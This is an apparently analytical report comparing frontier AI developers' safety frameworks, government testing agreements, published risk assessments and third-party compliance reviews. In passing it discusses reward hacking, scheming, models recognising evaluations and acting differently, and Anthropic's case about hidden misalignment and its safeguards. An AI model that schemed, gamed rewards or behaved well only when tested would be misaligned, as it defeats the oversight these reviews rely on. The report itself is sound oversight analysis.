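Nothing in the table entitles an institute to test a model before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes somewhat closer, because its conditional promise of third-party testing can evidently cover the institutes, both of which tested GPT-5. But it gives a government no more right to test than a private firm.

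The Seoul commitments set a common minimum for all ten companies, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and Magic. The clause on sharing sensitive details with home governments covers information, not model access, and the words "should" and "as appropriate" make it barely a promise. It might not apply to Cohere and Magic if they have no frontier model.

### Who has signed with CAISI and UK AISI

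In the United States, CAISI gets models through separate agreements with the developers. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

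Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, some twenty months after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, one of the leaders, signed on the same day as two second-tier developers, so a company's place in the race evidently doesn't determine when it signs.

Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft had announced a similar agreement with UK AISI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work under the agreements would include testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards. UK AISI has also had early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

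Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that, with the May announcement, every major American frontier developer had joined, a count that leaves out Meta. Seven weeks later, the US government was still pressing Meta to join. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described a voluntary programme to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) linked the request to growing worries about the security and safety of AI.

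As of June 24, 2026, Meta had written a promise to authorities into its framework but hadn't signed an agreement to let CAISI test its models. The reverse was true of xAI and Microsoft. A summary of internal risks doesn't replace a testing agreement, because the officials who read it have to take Meta's evidence on trust.

NIST's announcement doesn't mention Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere or Magic. Any of them could have an unannounced agreement, but readers have no way to know, and the Seoul minimum is too loose to infer one from.

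### What is public about the terms

The agreements provide for much more access than the frameworks do. NIST says CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" and can also assess models after release and do other research with the companies. Developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Its staff can test in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on AI and national security.

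This is close to the best access that outside testers get, and in classified work it goes further than private firms usually can. But "frequently" describes what companies tend to do, which their agreements may not require. A company might remove the safeguards for one model and leave them on for the next without breaking its agreement.

NIST doesn't specify which models a company has to submit, how long before a release CAISI gets them, what happens if the company wants to launch before the tests are finished, or whether CAISI can publish its findings without the company's permission. These terms determine how useful a test is. NIST's description would fit a hurried test followed by a confidential memo as well as a thorough test with a public report.

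The agreements also have purposes beyond safety. NIST lists information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A government may want to know how dangerous a model is and how far ahead of China's models it is. Officials can learn both from the same test, but those who care mainly about the lead over China have less reason to ask for a delay.

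In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but by September 10 it still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while many of its details stayed confidential. There are good reasons to keep a test question about nerve agents secret, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know how many weeks a test lasts.

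### Whether CAISI is independent

Unlike many private testers, a government institute doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on politicians. As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide it. An administration could presumably shrink CAISI or change its purpose without asking Congress.

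CAISI's leadership has already been a political matter. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days. White House officials had reportedly been concerned about his links to Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits between them were still unresolved in May. Anthropic had nonetheless renegotiated its agreement to let CAISI test its models.

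The question of independence arose more directly in November 2026. The White House had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre's name suggests that it is CAISI renamed.

A tester that answers informally to the White House could come under pressure to go easy on a favoured company or find fault with one that is out of favour, though nothing here shows that officials have altered a test result. If the institute published its methods and results, outsiders could at least look for signs of such pressure.

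### Whose evaluations the public can read

UK AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In early May, Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider an executive order requiring review of models before release.

CAISI's work is harder to track. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is more access than most frameworks promise. But NIST gave only the total, so readers can't tell how many of the models, if any, came from Microsoft or xAI, or whether a company changed a model in response to what CAISI found.

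Other sources on the second-tier developers don't settle whether government institutes have tested their models. xAI's testers of Grok 4 are unnamed and may or may not have included a government institute. Apollo Research, which tested Meta's Muse Spark, is private. Microsoft has an agreement with each institute, which is firm evidence that they can test its models, but not that they have.

If the institutes do publish less about second-tier models, this needn't mean that the companies refused to share them. An institute with limited staff would sensibly start with the most capable models, because those are the most likely to have a new dangerous ability. In either case, the public learns less about second-tier models.

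### When the framework leaves out the agreement

A company can easily end an agreement quietly if its framework doesn't mention it. Anthropic must publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It has no such duty for its agreement with CAISI, which it could renegotiate or drop without changing the policy. CAISI has already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the list of changes to Anthropic's policy doesn't mention the renegotiation.

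The same gap makes it hard to hold a company to its commitments. If Google released a model before CAISI had finished testing it, the release might violate their agreement but not Google's framework. Only CAISI and Google would know, and CAISI might stay quiet because it needs Google's goodwill to get the next model.

It also makes frameworks a poor guide to what governments see. Meta's framework seems to offer authorities more than Google's does, but by June 2026 Google had agreed to let CAISI test its models before release and Meta had not.

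Companies could fix much of this by adding a few sentences to their frameworks. These could name the institutes that will get each new frontier model, state the minimum time they will have to test it, and commit the company to announcing any release that goes ahead without their tests. The contracts and sensitive results could stay secret. The company would give up some freedom over its launch dates, which is probably the main reason such a voluntary promise is hard to get.

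## Publishing capability and risk assessments

Most people outside an AI company never see its agreement with a government institute or meet its testers, so they learn about the dangers of its models mainly from documents the company publishes. These are mostly system cards, which some companies call model cards or preparedness reports, and Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### What a useful assessment contains

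The assessment should specify the threshold and how close the model came to it. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, a model reaches the middle of the three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would be an attempt to build a weapon. Companies use substitutes, such as questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure, and OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold.

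Readers need that preset score as well as the result, because a model that gets 68 percent of the questions right is just below a limit of 70 percent but far above a limit of 40 percent. The comparison is worthless if the company chose the limit after seeing the result.

Developers sometimes can't say definitely whether a model has reached a threshold, and an assessment that explains this uncertainty is much more informative than one that only says "below threshold". OpenAI explains that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. When OpenAI couldn't rule this out, it has treated the model as having crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more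 subjective judgement than it would like.

The reader also needs to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it was allowed, and its scores with and without safeguards.

Test results alone don't explain a release decision, because two companies could get the same scores and only one release its model. In a useful report, the company explains how much risk remains with its safeguards in place and why it accepts that risk. It also marks what it leaves out. Some details, such as the steps of a successful attack, should stay secret, but readers who know something was omitted can at least ask about it.

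### What the frameworks promise to publish

| Framework | Contents | Timing | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Evaluations, safeguards, remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with some analyses in between | Legal, commercial, dangerous or private material, among other things; Anthropic discloses each redaction |
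| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Scope of testing, results, reasons for the decision; safeguards if the model is above High | None stated; applies to "major deployments" | Results and safeguards "may be redacted or summarized where necessary" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Details" of its risk assessments | "When a model launches" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | No public report in its section on disclosures | None | Not stated |
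| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Long list, including evaluators' access and signs of reward hacking | "In a timely manner in connection with the deployment" | Trade secrets and legally restricted material, with reasons where safe |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework of June 2026 | Results "will be documented", with no promise to publish them | None | Not stated |

Google and xAI promise the least. Google's section on disclosures covers governments and "other external organizations", which Google "may also consider" informing, but not the public. Google checks each new frontier model against its critical levels before the first general release. If the model has reached one, Google prepares a safety case, which it describes in its glossary as an "assessable argument", but it doesn't promise to publish it.

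Google does a new assessment of a later version of the same model only if the model has become materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier conclusion about the risk. For a modest update, there might be nothing new to publish.

xAI will assess its models before wide release and at least once a year, and will document the results. A confidential file would satisfy this. xAI's *Trust & Safety*, a page on its website, goes further and states that the company publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. That is a clear statement, but it describes a practice, and xAI could delete it without touching the framework.

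### How Meta's list compares

Meta writes that it "will publish a preparedness report" for every frontier release, whether or not it releases the weights. It lists the report's contents in more detail than any other company compared here. For each area of risk, the report will rate the model as critical, as high, or as moderate or lower, and give the results behind the rating. It will also describe how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, how much time and what resources they used, and what access they had.

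Meta will also report undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged. Its examples are reward hacking, in which a model scores well without properly doing the task, and scheming, in which it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Meta will also disclose any change in training that makes the model's written reasoning reflect less accurately what the model is doing. A company might be tempted to stay silent about this, because the change weakens the evidence from its own safety tests.

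The list also includes results from comparable models. Suppose a new model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If comparable models solve 38 percent, the result is ordinary for its generation, but if they solve 10 percent, the model is a large step forward and defenders have less time to prepare.

Some of Meta's wording is softer. The company promises "sufficient methodological detail" for open-source benchmarks, which outsiders can look up anyway. For private tests, where readers depend on its description, Meta promises to describe its methods but does not specify how much detail it will give. It gives scores for human experts only "where available and relevant".

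Meta promises to disclose known weaknesses in its tests, which covers problems like the evaluation awareness that Apollo Research found in Muse Spark. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company could omit such a problem unless it had been decisive in choosing to deploy.

OpenAI's list is shorter in other ways. It covers the scope of testing, the results for each category of risk that OpenAI tracks, the reasons for the decision and any other decisive context. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. The list doesn't include how much access and time evaluators had, results from comparable models or reward hacking. OpenAI's system cards may cover all of these, but its framework doesn't require them to.

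Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover much of what Meta's list does, including the company's threat models, its tests of abilities and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), and how well its safeguards work. They must also include two things that Meta's list lacks. Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. It must also revisit its previous report and describe where its safeguards have since departed from what that report described, which safety goals it missed, and whether its decisions to use risky models internally still look reasonable.

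### When readers get the report

Of these promises, OpenAI's commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework to publish details "when a model launches" comes closest to guaranteeing a report on release day. But OpenAI may publish them in a system card "or in other reporting", so a short blog post might be enough. The Preparedness Framework gives no date, even though OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised clearer guidance on how the company discloses its work. The framework also lets OpenAI decide which deployments are "major".

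Meta's "in a timely manner" could mean the same day or a month later. Meta can also try out a model on a limited percentage of users before the report exists. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than any Meta has previously tested on users or released, Meta will do a preliminary assessment before the trial and fix any materially greater risk it finds. The public reads about this in the report on the full release.

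Anthropic's policy doesn't tie its Risk Reports to model releases. It mentions system cards several times and says they come out with new models, but it doesn't promise a system card for each release.

A Risk Report covers the models that Anthropic had released by a cut-off date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after the cut-off and then took the full six months to publish its next report, readers could wait about seven months for a Risk Report that had to cover the model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If the model is only slightly more capable, readers would have to rely on its system card in the meantime, which the policy doesn't guarantee.

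OpenAI also has a six-month rule, but it only commits the company to deciding every six months whether to update the internal Model Report on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it considers the model at least as safe under a test in the European code of practice, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

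The last exemption is the strangest, because a company that releases models frequently will often have a stronger one a few weeks away, and people may keep using the older model long afterwards. The rule also concerns the Model Report itself, and OpenAI promises to publish only "details" of the assessments in that document.

Meta has a more useful rule on updates because readers don't have to wait for a scheduled revision. It will promptly revise a published preparedness report when something materially changes its assessment, such as a major incident or a decision to release the weights of a previously closed model.

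### What companies may leave out

Anthropic lists four grounds for removing material from a Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, so it hardly limits what Anthropic can remove. The procedure is stricter, because Anthropic will disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a short reason for each one, but warns that many of these reasons will be very general.

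OpenAI's wording allows it to summarise results instead of redacting them. A summary is easier to read than a redacted document, but it hides how much is missing. For example, OpenAI could write that "the model performed below experts on most tasks" even if the model had beaten them on the most dangerous task, and only someone with the full results would know. Meta says it will explain its redactions as far as it safely can, which is close to Anthropic's promise, but Meta doesn't say it will mark each one.

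A company can also leave uncomfortable reasoning out of what it publishes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow for the argument that a model adds little danger because a competitor's model is already as dangerous. The argument can be true, but if every developer relies on it, each can point to the others while the total risk grows.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise to disclose when they rely in certain ways on the argument that competitors are already creating the risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models with competitors' in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. OpenAI can lower its required safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if it publicly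 acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. The disclosure section of Google's framework doesn't require it to tell the public when it uses the argument.

### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) by August 14, within six months of the policy that introduced such reports. The report devotes more than 65 pages to one danger, that a misaligned model could cause harm in a setting where people rely on it heavily.

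The report breaks this danger down into eight claims, which let a reader find the weak points. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it already knows about will probably do little harm. It calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely", and it expects little harm from hidden misalignment that shows only in some situations. Two claims concern whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

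The argument depends heavily on the third claim, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 percent chance of such misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance that the safeguards work. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is then 2 percent of 40 percent, or 0.8 percent. If the chance of misalignment is instead 10 percent, the result is 4 percent, five times as much, even with the same estimate for the safeguards.

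Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training of the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason appears in the report's section on limitations, where Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If earlier models also behaved well because they recognised tests, two of the arguments would be weaker.

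In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. This may catch errors, but it shouldn't count as independent review, since the assessment is about Claude models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low.

The report also covers an unreleased model, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted. Anthropic calls it only "Model 2" and, in the part on misalignment, treats it and Mythos 5 as the two main models. This is unusually early disclosure, because a release-day report would not cover a model that only the company's staff can use. But if Anthropic later sells the model under another name, readers can connect the two only if the company tells them.

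The most striking disclosure was that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That figure counts all the exchanges, not attempts to build a weapon, and the users were contractors, not the general public. Still, the gap lasted 11 months, which is a long time for a company to go without a safeguard that it presents as central. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict that it had given in February.

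Readers would have had little chance of discovering this. They learned of it from a report in which Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report. This is a good argument for periodic reports, because a company can write an accurate system card on release day and later fail to maintain a safeguard. But Anthropic decides which departures are "noteworthy", so the rule works only if the company looks for its own mistakes and admits them.

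### OpenAI's notice about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI published a finding earlier than it had promised to. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It had come to this conclusion the night before. The Preparedness Framework promises findings only for deployments, so OpenAI could have waited until release. Defenders had more than three weeks' warning before OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical on September 1.

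The notice gave a clear threshold result, but that result would have been hard to check against the framework. Version 2 says that OpenAI has no Critical models and expects to update the framework again before it has one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite came after Astra had neared the threshold. OpenAI hadn't promised to update the framework first, but readers had to judge its most serious finding so far by a version it had meant to replace before then.

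OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewrite since. The Safety section of its newsroom listed no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, 2026. It did list an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7 and an addendum to Astra's system card, covering GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. Publishing an addendum saves OpenAI from repeating tests that still apply, but readers have to read both documents and decide which of Astra's results also hold for Terra.

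In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, which led the other five areas the institute assessed. It credited OpenAI's broader set of evaluations and the variety of its outside testers. Both reasons have more to do with a company's testing than with what its framework requires it to publish, and OpenAI's lead is consistent with its practice being better than its written commitments.

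### After the late reports of 2025

When a framework sets no date for publishing a report, the model can come out first, as happened at Google and xAI in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one in August. A late report still helps researchers, but by then customers have already chosen the model, and people who want to misuse it have had a head start on those trying to warn about its risks.

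That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that xAI do more risk assessment and publish its completed evaluations in its coming model cards. It also recommended that Google DeepMind publish results for models without their safety guardrails.

xAI has followed much of this advice in practice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses the model's abilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each of them it describes the method as well as the results. This is a real improvement on a launch with no report.

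But xAI's newer framework makes future cards harder to interpret. The June 30, 2026 edition says that xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before it accepts a risk, but it never describes those tiers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same phrase and describes tiers for three of its four categories. Someone reading a newer Grok model's card could learn its score on a biology test but have no published threshold to compare it with.

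Google has revised its framework twice since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither revision added a release-day deadline to the section on disclosures, so Google could repeat its 2025 delay without breaking the framework.

The Seoul clause on public transparency sets a minimum here too for Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and Magic. It doesn't require a report on each model, a threshold result or a publication date, so a general description of how a company tests its models would arguably satisfy it.

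## Outside review of whether a company follows its framework

Anthropic itself disclosed that contractors had used its models for 11 months without the bioweapon filters. To catch such a lapse without relying on the company, an outsider needs access to its internal records and permission to compare them with its promises, but few developers have agreed to this.

### Compliance, adequacy and security

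A compliance review checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Anthropic has promised to commission one about once a year. The reviewer might ask whether Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on time and whether at least 200 employees got the unredacted version.

In May 2026, METR (2026) did an adequacy review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, judging whether its reasoning was good enough. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. A compliance reviewer might have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had published the report its policy required.

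A security audit checks how well a company protects its systems and data. OpenAI undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether its controls worked over a period of time. It is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. These audits make theft of a model less likely, but they don't show whether OpenAI tested the model properly before releasing it.

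### How a compliance review works

Compliance reviews are routine in banking, aviation and nuclear power, but AI companies had no practical guide to running one until *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) set out the choices a company would face.

The company first needs a reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm could lead the review and bring in an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. METR is among the authors' own institutions, so they aren't entirely disinterested.

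The reviewer then needs evidence, and the paper sorts it by how far it takes the reviewer into the company:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence includes internal reports and the emails in which managers approve decisions.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and watching people do the work.
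- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the models themselves.

A reviewer with only Anthropic's organisation chart and board minutes would probably not have noticed that the filters were missing. Comparing the system logs with the company's description of its safeguards would have given the reviewer a much better chance.

Next, the reviewer judges the evidence. The simplest method is to mark each promise, as written, as a pass or a fail. This is cheap and easy to follow, but it works badly for vague promises. A more precise method is to break each promise into controls, specific measures the reviewer can check. In the paper's example, the company wants the safety case for a model to stay accurate after release. The controls include having two members of staff monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a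 random sample of controls and notes where the company's practice differs from them. The company, or a firm it hires, would draw up the controls before the review, so it could make them easy to pass.

The company also decides what to disclose. It could keep the whole review secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. In the nuclear industry, the results of reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators are confidential, though a plant can disclose that it has had one. Outsiders learn very little from such an announcement. A summary is more reassuring if the reviewer writes it, because the company then can't leave out the worst findings.

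Finally, the company needs to decide what to do if it fails. It could carry on as before, or delay a release or training run until it has fixed the problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which actions to delay and which failures would delay them. This makes it harder for the company to dismiss a failure as unimportant shortly before a launch.

The paper combines these choices into three versions:

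| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Judge the promises as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share the details privately |
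| After a failure | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the less demanding versions for their first review. But the minimalist version would give outsiders hardly any assurance, because an accounting firm would read some high-level documents and the company would announce that a review had taken place, without having to change anything.

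### What a review costs

The direct costs are the reviewer's fees and the time of managers, lawyers and other staff. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so they are a greater burden for small companies. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may be too expensive for some of them. Expense could be a fair excuse for Magic to forgo a review, but not for Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA. A company can save money by doing an internal review first and appointing one person to deal with the reviewer.

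A reviewer can also leak or misuse what they see. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper reports that in one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive files in a supervised room.

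The result may also be wrong. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their clients, and a stronger one if they sell the same company other services. This is awkward for evaluation firms, whose work on a company's models qualifies them to judge its technical evidence. Employees may also withhold information from reviewers, for fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on the next launch. But some employees tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management.

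Vague frameworks are perhaps the hardest problem for outside reviewers. Google promises to involve outside experts "as needed", so a reviewer could hardly find that it had broken this promise. OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had a Critical model, but didn't, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that expectation counts as a commitment. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a specific action, which would also make the frameworks more useful to everyone else.

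Even with these drawbacks, a review could benefit the company's competitors as well as the public. Meta and OpenAI had both defined acceptable risk partly by comparison with what other developers release. If a company knew that its competitors were keeping to their safeguards, it would have less reason to weaken its own.

### Anthropic's compliance review before and after the rewrite

The Future of Life Institute recorded that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, already included a roughly annual third-party review of its procedural commitments. The promise probably dates from version 2.0 of October 2024, because Anthropic described the two updates from 2.0 to 2.2 as minor changes to thresholds and security. Version 2 also called for outside experts to give input on Anthropic's assessments of its models and safeguards, but Anthropic wrote only that it "may" ask them again before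 making final decisions.

After rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic still promises, in version 3.4, to commission a compliance review on "approximately an annual basis". This promise was presumably in the rewritten policy from the start, because no changelog entry since version 3.0 mentions adding it.

By the standards of these frameworks, this is a firm commitment. Anthropic writes that it "will" commission the review, and the review happens on a schedule rather than depending on a judgement about a model. But the policy doesn't specify who the reviewer should be, what evidence they get, what Anthropic must publish or what happens if it fails. Anthropic could do the minimum on each of these points and still keep its promise, as long as the review happened on time.

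Anthropic should have had at least one outside compliance review by now. Its log of policy updates includes its own 2024 account of where it had fallen short, but as of the May 2026 update, the log listed no findings from an outside review. Anthropic may have commissioned one and kept the results private, which the policy allows.

Anthropic also limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had briefed its Long-Term Benefit Trust and disclosed every redaction, but wouldn't decide whether a model was safe to release. In Version 3, Anthropic also separates its own plans from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but can't commit to following alone. It treats the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic could therefore pass a compliance review while missing some of its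 most important safety goals, provided it reported missing them.

### When Anthropic must get a Risk Report reviewed

Version 3 of Anthropic's framework added an adequacy review, in which outsiders assess the argument in a Risk Report. Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of getting comprehensive public reviews, and calls the arrangement an experiment. The framework requires a review in only two situations.

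One is that the Trust asks for it. The other is that the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This can happen in either of two ways:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
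- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly and the pace it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Both are very high bars. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second doesn't cover cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would be no faster, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed unless its models could also replace its research staff. The change makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. But the threshold also triggers outside review, so a model could transform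 Anthropic's research without anyone outside having to check the company's account of the danger.

A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The head of the policy's implementation, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets this definition. The reasoning seems to be that Anthropic doesn't need to appoint a reviewer if the public can check the argument. This is reasonable up to a point, but publishing an argument doesn't guarantee that a qualified person will spend weeks checking it.

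Anthropic (2026) leaves out the conditions on its transparency page, where it says that Risk Reports are "subject to review by independent external parties". A table in the policy also seems to commit Anthropic to a review of every report once a model crosses the research threshold, but the narrower rule applies because, according to a footnote, this part of the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

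### Who reviews the report and what they can publish

Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, to understand how such tests can mislead, and to have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. These rules don't clearly exclude an organisation that earns much of its income from AI companies, as long as it doesn't depend on them entirely.

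Anthropic can withhold material from the outside reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive. It can divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. Nobody outside the company has to see the whole argument, so reviewers could miss a weakness that is only apparent from comparing two sections.

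Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, note where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether the hidden material matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. Their judgment of the redactions is especially useful because ordinary readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a trade secret or the weakest part of the argument.

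Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gives its outside testers.

The main weakness is that reviewers comment only after management has decided that the risk assessment is good enough. The chief executive and the head of the policy's implementation approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers get it within a week of that. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. The review rules don't oblige the company to answer criticism or hold back a model.

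### What the Trust can do

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, and over time they can appoint a majority of its board. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, the power to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the right to regular briefings.

The Trust's power to request a review is the most important of these, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how much Anthropic has redacted. If the Trust asks, Anthropic has to comply. But the review can be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers found.

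The Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which suggested using it at least for the next one. The August report would have been a good place to start, since it disclosed the missing filters and based much of its case on the claim that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

### What METR found

METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, and Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required any of them. Two covered separate reports on sabotage. The third covered part of the February Risk Report, which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

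METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in October 2025. It saw drafts with and without redactions and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result of these exchanges. This process probably improved the report, but it also meant that METR was partly judging a text it had helped to shape.

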